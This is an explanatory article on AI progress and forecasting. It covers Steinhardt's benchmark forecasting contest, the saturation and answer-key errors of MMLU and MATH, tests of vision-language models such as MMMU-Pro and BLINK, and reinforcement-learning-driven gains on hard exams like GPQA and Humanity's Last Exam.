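Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best published score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, so each forecast had a range as well as a central estimate. The prize for each benchmark totaled $5,000 across the four years, or about $20 per person per question, which was a small incentive.

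The four benchmarks were:

- MMLU, the four-choice exam in 57 subjects.
- MATH, a set of problems from American high-school mathematics contests. Models have to produce the answer instead of choosing from a list. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90%, and the best model of early 2021 scored 6.9%.
- Something-Something v2, a set of about 221,000 short videos in 174 categories of action. As *PKS^4* (2026) explains, the categories differ in subtle details of motion and of how objects interact, so recognising the objects is not enough.
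- Adversarial CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which an attacking program alters slightly to mislead the classifier. The program may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

### The results for June 2022

Raw percentage points are a poor measure of surprise, because a point is harder to gain near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Log-odds correct for this. If forecasters expected a score $f$ and the result was $r$, the surprise is

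$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

On this scale, going from 80% to 90% counts as much as going from 10% to 20%, and twice as much as going from 50% to 60%.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) | Surprise (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
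| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

A surprise of 1.94 means the ratio of right to wrong answers was seven times what forecasters expected. For MMLU, the ratio was about one and a half times what they expected. Adjusting for the 25% score expected from guessing on MMLU would raise its surprise to 0.56 without changing the order.

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The two vision results fell inside, though somewhat towards the edges. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had complained about this limit before any results were in. He later estimated about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside the interval without the limit, but thought this very unlikely for MATH. A separate group of forecasters, whom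 Steinhardt paid about $2,500 and who had no such limit, had given only about a 25% chance that models would score above 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

The MATH result also depended on a single day, because Google announced Minerva, the model that achieved it, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high and the surprise would have been about −0.7. The forecasters would still have been wrong about the following years. They had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and Minerva almost reached the 2025 figure three years early.

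Much of Minerva's score came from changes in method, which Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists. Google further trained PaLM, an existing language model, on technical text. The model wrote out its working before answering. It also solved each problem many times and submitted the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored only 7 points higher than one with 62 billion. MATH's creators had warned that increasing model size alone was raising scores very slowly and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were largely right, but the better algorithms arrived within eighteen months.

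### Why four benchmarks cannot settle the question

The contest supports the narrow conclusion that, in the year to June 2022, these two text scores rose faster than the forecasters expected and these two vision scores did not. It is much weaker evidence about progress in language and vision in general.

Each domain had only two benchmarks, and the two text results were not independent. Chinchilla, which set the MMLU record, and Minerva were both large language models. An unexpected improvement in such models would raise both scores, so the two surprises may be little more informative than one.

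One of the vision benchmarks tests robustness to attacks rather than recognition of ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The same photographs can give a score of 66.6% when someone is attacking the classifier. No text benchmark in the contest involved an attack. A fair comparison would use attacks on both images and text, or on neither, and only the video benchmark comes close to allowing the second.

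Whether a result was surprising is also a poor guide to how close models were to human performance. Steinhardt's charts used 90% as a rough figure for expert performance on all four benchmarks. By that measure, models in June 2022 had closed 84% of the gap on video and 71% on adversarial CIFAR-10, compared with 65% on MMLU and 56% on MATH. The text scores had risen faster than expected but were still further from the assumed human level than the vision scores.

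*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 resolved questions from a forecasting tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other measures, such as computing power and the number of papers. The biggest misses included both text and image benchmarks, and Prieto saw no common cause. He did not report the average error for each domain, so his review cannot show whether progress exceeded forecasts by more in language than in vision.

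Surveys of researchers may show the same difference as Steinhardt's contest. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting, experts in a 2016 AI Impacts survey expected too little progress in language and too much in games and robotics. Robots need to move and grip things as well as see, so slow progress in robotics is weak evidence about progress in vision.

### Experts and superforecasters try again

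Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, after a one-hour forecasting exercise with his research group.

For MATH, they listed possible improvements and estimated what each would add, such as 8 points from a better way of choosing among solutions and 5 from more training on mathematics. They also extrapolated from past scores, which had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 71% in a year at 60% of that pace. Steinhardt's final forecast was 73%.

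For MMLU, the group noticed that two existing models were good at different subjects. Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A model with both strengths would gain about 20 points on a third of the exam, raising the record from 67.5% to 74.2% without any new invention. Allowing for further progress, Steinhardt forecast 82%. Hypermind's median at the time was 72.5%, below the 74.2% estimated for a combined model.

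The results in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt reports that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. Hypermind's forecasters had a median of 64.1% for MATH. The MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was far outside it for the second year in a row. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt.

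Forecasters probably learned from the first year's surprise, but the two text questions had also become easier to predict, because Minerva had already made its large gain on MATH and developers were known to be training larger models. OpenAI's GPT-4 then set the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics set the MATH record.

Many people still expected too little. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, about AI and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what later happened:

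| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave more probability to fast progress than superforecasters did on all four questions, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate and weapons. Some superforecasters seem to have been unaware that Minerva had just reached 50% on MATH. Their first-round forecasts gave only a 5% chance of scores above 55%.

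None of these four questions involved images, and Steinhardt's second review scored only MATH and MMLU, so the comparison between text and vision forecasts effectively ended after one year. Forecasters kept improving their predictions for text.

Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The match may be partly luck, because many of the benchmark's problems later turned out to contain errors. On OSWorld, where a model carries out simple tasks on a computer, they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%, which is 0.57 higher in log-odds. OSWorld requires planning as well as reading a screen, so it isn't a clean test of vision.

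### MMLU and MATH reach saturation

MMLU scores rose from well below the estimated expert score to nearly level with it in less than three years.

| Date | Model | MMLU score | Share of the gap to experts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | 29% |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% | 54% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% | 66% |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | 77% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 95% |

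By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, which left little for the benchmark to measure, partly because its answer key contains errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of these questions had errors. After weighting subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

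The faults include wrong answers in the key, questions with several right answers or none, and questions that refer to a missing text, such as an econometrics question about "equation 16" of a book. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. The official answer to one virology question about preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa.

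These errors made models look less capable than they were. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, which looks like a shared weakness, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. With the faulty questions removed, the largest Llama 3.1 model moved from 16th place to joint first. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on correct ones, which Gema and colleagues suggest may be a sign that the models had memorised the answer key.

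If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, a perfect test-taker would earn 93.5% from the sound ones and perhaps another point or two by luck, so the practical maximum is about 94% or 95%. In 2022 Metaculus forecast a score of 93% for 2025, only one or two points below that maximum.

The errors also affect the human baseline. The expert estimate of 89.8% comes partly from real exams, which had their own answer keys. Experts who answered 89.8% of sound questions correctly and guessed on faulty ones would score about 86% on MMLU itself. By that rough calculation, GPT-4 had already matched the experts in March 2023.

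Scores on MATH rose in the same way, from a lower starting point. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3%, although the forecasting rules excluded it because the human contestants had no calculators. By 2025 researchers considered MATH largely saturated and were testing models on newly released competitions instead.

### The video and adversarial tests since 2022

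Scores on the two vision benchmarks have changed much less. *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (2026) compares video classifiers on Something-Something v2 and lists two strong systems from Meta, V-JEPA at 74.3% and V-JEPA 2 at 74.0%, both slightly below the 2022 record of 75.3%. The comparison covers selected models of moderate size, so the current record may be higher. The 90% figure for human performance was only an assumption, so it is also unclear how many of the remaining errors are due to ambiguous videos rather than the classifiers.

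The record for adversarial CIFAR-10 is better documented. In April 2026 the top score on the RobustBench leaderboard was 73.71%, from a classifier published in 2024. That is 7 points, or 0.34 in log-odds, above the June 2022 result. The MMLU score rose by 1.12 in log-odds in the year after June 2022.

Robustness scores can fall after publication, because a classifier passes only until someone finds a better attack. A classifier $f$ resists all allowed attacks on an image $x$ of category $y$ only if

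$$f(x + \delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_i |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and colour values run from 0 to 1. Nobody can try every change, so the benchmark uses a standard set of four attacks, and the score is an upper limit on true robustness. One classifier scored 75.28% against the standard attacks, and Bunzel calls it the most robust. RobustBench ranks it second, because a stronger attack cut its score to 73.10%.

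*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) introduced the classifier that now holds the record and fitted scaling laws to this kind of training. The laws predict that robustness will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. From a small test on images that had fooled their best model, the researchers estimated that human performance would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer shows its original category.

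The ceiling is far above the current record, so the benchmark is not saturated. Progress may have stagnated, or scores may be flat because there have been fewer attempts. All 98 classifiers in Bunzel's 2026 survey of this benchmark date from 2024 or earlier.

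## 2023 to 2025: General models answer exam questions about images but misread simple ones

The two vision benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest tested classifiers built for a single task. From 2023, most attention went to vision-language models, which can respond to almost any question about a picture. These models scored well below final-year students on college exam questions with images in 2023, but matched the best of them by 2026. Models in 2024 did far worse than ordinary adults on simple questions about shapes, directions and distances.

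The results are compatible, because exam questions depend heavily on knowledge and reasoning. Models can even answer some of them without the picture.

### How a vision-language model works

Most vision-language models of 2023 joined two networks that developers had trained separately. The first was an image encoder, usually a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its surroundings. A 336 × 336 pixel picture cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.

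The second network is a language model. It works with vectors too, but its vectors stand for tokens of text, so a connector has to translate between the two. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, describe several designs. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector maps each image vector $z_i$ into the language model's own space, in the simplest case by multiplying it by a learned matrix $W$:

$$h_i = W z_i$$

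The language model then receives the translated image vectors followed by the tokens of the question, $t_1, \dots, t_m$, and estimates the probability of each possible next token:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid h_1, \dots, h_n, t_1, \dots, t_m)$$

The model adds one token at a time to the sequence until the answer is complete. The picture is, in effect, several hundred extra words placed before the question.

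Other models connect the parts differently. BLIP-2 leaves the image encoder and language model unchanged and trains a small set of "queries" that extract information from the encoder's output. Fuyu feeds image patches almost directly into the language model, without a separate encoder.

Adding an encoder to a finished language model takes little compute, but the language model has by then learned mostly from text. Natively multimodal models learn from both text and pictures during pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one and lists text, code, images, audio and video in its pretraining data, though its output is still text.

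Developers use the word "native" loosely. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI as native, but Moonshot built it by training an existing model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion mixed text and image tokens. The company says joint training improved both language and vision, whereas adding vision to a finished model weakens one or the other.

### College exams with pictures

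MMMU is the visual counterpart of the text exam MMLU. About 50 college students collected its 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from art history to electrical engineering. The pictures include photographs, diagrams, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures, and 94% of the questions are multiple choice. MMMU leaves out law and linguistics because its creators could not find enough questions with pictures.

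The human baseline comes from 90 final-year college students, three for each of the 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks but not the internet. The overall scores were 76.2% for the weakest students, 82.6% for the middle ones and 88.6% for the best. Each score combines students from different subjects, so no single student could be expected to reach any of them across all 30 subjects.

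GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images, scored 56.8% on the same 900 questions in 2023. Guessing gives 22.1%, so GPT-4V had closed 57% of the gap between guessing and the middle experts. GPT-4o reached 69.1% in May 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5, slightly above the middle experts. By then, laboratories were turning to a harder version of the test.

These scores depend on knowledge and reasoning as well as perception. When experts examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes, they attributed 35% to misreading the picture, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. The first two categories are hard to separate. For example, GPT-4V detected the double circles in a computer-science diagram but lacked the knowledge to interpret them, and the experts counted such cases as missing knowledge.

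### Answering without looking

Researchers can check how much a score depends on the pictures by removing them. Yue and colleagues gave the text of the MMMU questions to language models that accept no images. Three of these models had a counterpart that accepts images, so comparing each pair shows how much the pictures added. The scores below are for the 10,500 test questions, on which guessing would score 23.9%.

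| Language model | Text only | Counterpart with images | Score with images | Share of the gain over guessing available from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 31.0% | LLaVA-1.5 | 33.6% | 73% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 31.2% | BLIP-2 | 34.0% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 33.8% | GPT-4V | 55.7% | 31% |

LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 scored less than three points higher with the pictures than without them. A system that had never seen the image could have achieved nearly three-quarters of their score above chance. GPT-4V gained 22 points from the pictures, so its score was much better evidence that it could use them.

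A model can answer a question about an image without looking at it in two main ways. The first is to use what it already knows, which works when the question doesn't depend on the picture. One question shows a cartoon about the Grange, an American farmers' movement, and asks which group supported the movement most. Anyone who knows the history can choose "Western farmers" without seeing the cartoon.

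In other cases the options reveal the answer. One question asks for the labels on five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium. Only one option lists the stages in their biological order, so a model that has learned the order can pick it without checking which label points where. Llama 3, a text-only model, picked that option while writing that it could not see the image.

A correct answer from a text-only model shows that the question can be answered from the text, but not that a vision-language model ignored the picture. Not every visual benchmark can be answered from text alone. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, for example, the best model got very little right without the images and videos.

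Models can even do slightly better than chance at judging distance from a blank image. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two regions in a picture was farther away, but gave them a blank image. The models were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tended to choose the higher region, which is a reasonable guess for most photographs.

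### MMMU-Pro

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the exam to make such shortcuts less useful. They first ran four text-only models ten times on every question and removed any question that at least three of the models usually got right. From the rest, they drew 60 questions per subject and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. Reviewers then discarded 70 questions that had little to do with their pictures, leaving 1,730.

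The last change added a second copy of each question as a photograph or screenshot containing the question and its options. The model receives only this image. The official score is the average of the scores on the ten-option and image-only versions.

GPT-4o's results show the effect of each step. The shares in the table are relative to the middle experts.

| Version | GPT-4o | Guessing | Middle experts | Share of the gap closed |
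|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU | 69.1% | 22.1% | 82.6% | 78% |
| Filtered, four options | 64.7% | 24.9% | 82.1% | 70% |
| Filtered, ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% | 80.8% | 61% |
| Everything inside the image | 49.7% | 12.4% | 80.8% | 55% |

Most of the drop came from the extra options, and only part of that was lost luck. Suppose GPT-4o knew a fraction $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest. Its four-option score implies

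$$k + (1-k) \times 0.249 = 0.647, \qquad k = 0.53$$

With ten options, the same knowledge would give a score of 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128, or 59%. The model actually scored 54%, so the added options also caused it to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Yue and colleagues observed that models often pick the closest option instead of working out an answer.

GPT-4o's transcriptions of the text in the photographs matched the original wording 92% of the time, and telling it to transcribe the question first hardly changed its score, so reading the text was not the main difficulty. Of 60 sampled mistakes it made on the image-only version, 46% were reasoning errors.

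The expert scores for MMMU-Pro, which run from 73.0% to 85.4%, are estimates. The researchers recalculated them from the experts' earlier answers, assuming that people do equally well when the question is inside the picture. That assumption is plausible but untested.

LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro* page lists the figures that laboratories have published themselves since then. All the figures below are for models without tools such as a programming language.

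| Date | Model | MMMU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 51.9% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 78.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 84.1% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, which Moonshot reported on its launch page, is above the middle experts' estimated 80.8% and just below the best experts' 85.4%. Much of the rise since 2024 seems to come from better reasoning. GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower, at 62.7%, when it answered without first working through the problem.

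Other testers report higher figures, but they do not all run the same test. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), which uses the easier four-option version, reports 90.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, about two points above the best experts' estimated score of 88.6% on that version. It reports 87.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 6.5 points more than Google's own figure. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon first, at 89% each.

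MMMU-Pro now barely distinguishes the best models. The five highest laboratory-reported scores on LLM Reference range from 81.6% to 84.1%, which gives a value of about 0.9 on the saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and has stopped running it on new models.

Laboratories are also dropping MMMU-Pro. The result tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, have no MMMU-Pro score. Neither do those on Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4, which reports tests on charts and professional project files instead. Anthropic left the benchmark out for its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could not rule out that the questions had entered the training data, according to *Section 6*, a summary of the model's system card.

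### Tests that need little knowledge

While models were improving on exams, several groups built tests that require accurate visual perception but almost no education. The first was MMVP, which Tong and colleagues published in January 2024. It has 150 pairs of photographs, each with a question about a visible difference, such as which way an animal is facing. A model gets the point only if it answers correctly for both photographs, so guessing gives 25%. People scored 95.7%, Google's Gemini 40.7% and GPT-4V 38.7%.

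Tong and colleagues chose the pairs by looking for different pictures to which CLIP, a widely used image encoder, gave almost the same vector. A language model that receives nearly identical vectors for two pictures has little chance of telling them apart. The method is good for finding a weakness in encoders, but it favors pairs that models are likely to get wrong, which inflates the failure rate.

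BLINK, which Fu and colleagues released in April 2024, turns 14 classic computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. For example, models have to say which of two marked points is closer to the camera, find the same spot in two photographs of one object, or choose the missing piece of a jigsaw. People scored 95.7%, GPT-4V 51.3% and Gemini 45.7%. Random guessing would score 38.1%.

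GPT-4V took all three tests, which makes it possible to compare its results on exams and simple perception.

| Benchmark | Human score | Guessing | GPT-4V | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 82.6% (middle experts) | 22.1% | 56.8% | 57% |
| BLINK | 95.7% | 38.1% | 51.3% | 23% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 25.0% | 38.7% | 19% |

Most adults could answer nearly all BLINK questions but would get most MMMU questions wrong, so GPT-4V scored closer to specialists in their own subjects than to ordinary people on tasks they can do at a glance.

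*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, July 2024) showed the same weakness with even simpler pictures. A program drew the images, so the answer key contains no errors of judgment. The seven tasks include counting how often two lines cross, saying whether two circles overlap, naming the circled letter in a word and counting the rows and columns of a grid. Four leading models averaged about 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got roughly three-quarters right. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test this.

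The title overstates the result. A blind system could not get three-quarters of these questions right, and the same models could describe photographs in detail. They had trouble judging exact positions, especially where shapes touch or overlap.

ZeroBench, from February 2025, has 100 questions that require careful looking and several steps of reasoning. Roberts and colleagues kept only questions that the models of the time could not answer, and all 20 models they tested scored 0%, as intended.

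Scores on ZeroBench have since risen a good deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model page from July 2026, lists a score of 23% for its model, or 41% when the model can write and run Python programs. The highest score in Moonshot's comparison is 46%, for a competing model with Python. For these scores, models had five attempts at each question instead of the original one.

Kimi K3 scored 18 points higher with Python than without it on ZeroBench, but less than 2 points higher on MMMU-Pro. One likely explanation is that a program can crop, enlarge or measure parts of a picture, which helps more when a detail is hard to see than when a question requires knowledge of the subject.

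Progress on the three tests from 2024 is harder to follow. MMVP, BLINK and the line-and-circle tasks are not among the ten vision benchmarks on Moonshot's page, and they don't appear on the launch pages for Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra. Developers who report perception scores at all now tend to use newer benchmarks, so the 2024 scores may not describe current models.

### General models and specialist systems

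A model might perceive an image accurately but be unable to describe it in words. Ramachandran and colleagues tried to separate these two abilities by testing seven general models on standard computer-vision tasks and comparing them with systems built for each task. These tasks normally require a box, an outline or a map of distances, which models that output only text cannot draw, so the researchers broke each task into many small questions.

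- To find an object, they divided the picture into a grid and asked which cells contained part of it. They discarded the empty cells and repeated the question on what was left until only the object remained.
- For segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category, a simple program first grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture. The model then named the category of each group.
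- For depth, the model judged which of two regions was farther away. The researchers combined many such judgments into a ranking of the whole picture.

Segmentation scores depend on how well a predicted region $A$ overlaps the true region $B$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions do not touch. In the detection test, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. The small questions limit how precise any answer can be, so the researchers also ran the specialist systems under the same restrictions.

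| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Best specialist | Specialist with the same restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification on ImageNet (accuracy) | 77.2% | 90.9% | – |
| Detection (average precision) | 60.6 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Segmentation (average overlap) | 44.9 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Depth (rank correlation) | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o trailed the specialists on every task, and the restrictions explain only part of the gap. In segmentation, the restrictions lowered the specialist's score by about 5 points, but GPT-4o still scored 16 points below the restricted specialist. On ImageNet, some of the specialist's lead probably comes from having learned the benchmark's labelling conventions.

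The models did worst on geometry. When asked which way surfaces faced, GPT-4o gave answers on the left-right axis that had a correlation of −0.14 with the truth, slightly worse than random. Several models systematically confused left with right. The reasoning model o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o at naming objects but better at judging which way surfaces faced, with a correlation of 0.22.

Models also had trouble expressing their answers. GPT-4o's detection score was 17.7 instead of 60.6 when it was simply asked for the coordinates of a box. Tests that rely on a model's first answer can therefore underestimate its visual ability.

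The comparison is little help in judging models against people, because it set them against specialist systems and no volunteers did the same tasks. It also covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and Ramachandran and colleagues expected later ones to close much of the gap through direct training on such tasks. There are signs of this on Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4, where the computer-vision company Roboflow says, without giving scores, that Gemini 4 Argon came first in Roboflow's own object-detection tests.

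### A decade of scene descriptions

*Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI* (Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein, 2021) compared one-sentence descriptions of scenes of human behaviour written by models and by people. The models' descriptions agreed with people's far less than people's descriptions agreed with one another.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 pictures. The first four models are captioning systems, and the other five are general models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 3. Half of the pictures come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and the rest are film stills in which people interact in complicated ways.

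Twenty online workers described each picture, and another 50 voted on the best descriptions to choose a reference. The researchers then converted every sentence into a vector and calculated the cosine of the angle between it and the reference's vector, which is close to 1 when the sentences have similar meanings.

The early systems' descriptions of everyday photographs were about as good as the lowest-ranked human ones, but their descriptions of film stills were much worse. The 2017 system described a picture of a laughing boy getting an injection from a nurse as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." The general models' descriptions came close to the top-ranked human ones on both sets. These models did about as well on 100 pictures that the researchers had never put online, so memorisation of the film stills is unlikely to explain the result.

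The researchers also sorted the mistakes into five types:

- Detection errors, where the model misses an important object.
- Recognition errors, where it takes one object for another, such as a lamp for a gun.
- Hallucinations, where it mentions something that is not there.
- Scene-understanding errors, where it recognises an important object but leaves it out of the description.
- Spatial-dependence errors, where its description relies on different parts of the picture from those that people use.

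To find spatial-dependence errors, the fifth type, they covered a third of the picture at a time and recorded how much each description changed. The first four types had almost disappeared in the general models, but the fifth remained, though it did the least harm. Descriptions without errors had an average similarity of 0.71 to the reference, compared with 0.56 for those with a spatial-dependence error and 0.38 for those with a hallucination.

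The scoring method may overrate recent models because it relies on vectors from GPT and Gemini, the same families as the models that did best. The researchers found that its scores agreed with human raters better than the raters agreed with one another, but they checked this only on descriptions from three of the early systems.

A one-sentence description is also an easy test of visual perception, because the writer chooses what to mention. A model can describe people fleeing a fire without being able to count them or determine which of two is closer. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that models match people on all perceptual tasks, citing the failures with orientation, counting and spatial relations that Tong and colleagues found.

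## 2024 to 2026: Hard text tests are solved, and computer use follows

Between 2024 and 2026, language models went from missing most questions on some of the hardest text exams to answering nearly all of them correctly. Training on problems with checkable answers probably explains much of the rise. Models that operate a computer by looking at its screen started far behind but improved at a similar rate. By mid-2026 they outscored people on OSWorld, the best-known test of that skill.

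### Learning from answers that a program can check

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the code the model wrote, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

In a simple version, an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

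$$(r - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the attempt and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over all attempts at the same problem. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change that raises that probability fastest. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, so $\bar{r}$ is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it solves some of the time.

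If checking a result or starting again leads to more right answers, training makes the model do it more often, and nobody has to write out the solutions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model to learn long written reasoning this way.

Exam questions with a single right answer closely resemble the problems used to train AI models, so it makes sense that exam scores rose quickly. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to raise scores through reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate progress on work that is harder to check.

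The timing fits too, since text scores rose between 2023 and late 2025 while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. The exact contribution is unknown. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of autumn 2026, to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

### GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level, four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its builders kept questions where experts agreed with the answer key and most scientists from other fields answered incorrectly, even with a web search. This selection makes the original experts' scores an unfair baseline. OpenAI later gave the test to people with doctorates, who scored about 70%.

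GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, missing about eight questions. The six models in OpenAI's comparison range from 92.6% to 96.0%. With so few questions, a score near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test barely distinguishes between them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic already considered the test saturated when its model scored 94%.

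METR found another sign that GPQA is saturated. Weaker models did worse on the questions that took experts longer, but the strongest models did not. One would expect this if many of the remaining errors came from faulty questions, though METR lists that only as a possibility to investigate.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark and consists of research-level problems. On the second version of Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the published percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, which would mean that GPT-6 Astra missed one.

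FrontierMath Tier 4 has no human baseline. The closest comparison is Epoch AI's contest on easier FrontierMath problems, where the average team solved 19% in a few hours. That result is weak evidence of what a specialist could do in a month.

Once a model solves nearly every problem in a test, open problems measure its ability better. In 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found with GPT-6 Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240, set by the mathematician Julia Stadlmann, who had improved on a bound of 246 that had stood for more than a decade.

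### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects. Early scores were low partly because its creators rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. The best model of early 2025 scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 74.2% for the new model.

The 8% was for a model working alone, while Claude Fable 5.2 had tools such as web search, which can let a model find the answer instead of working it out. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic guarded against this by blocking websites known to discuss the exam, having a second model review every transcript, and marking an answer wrong if the model had looked it up in such a source.

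R&D World (2026) collected the scores of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, and Vellum, a software company, reported those of Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
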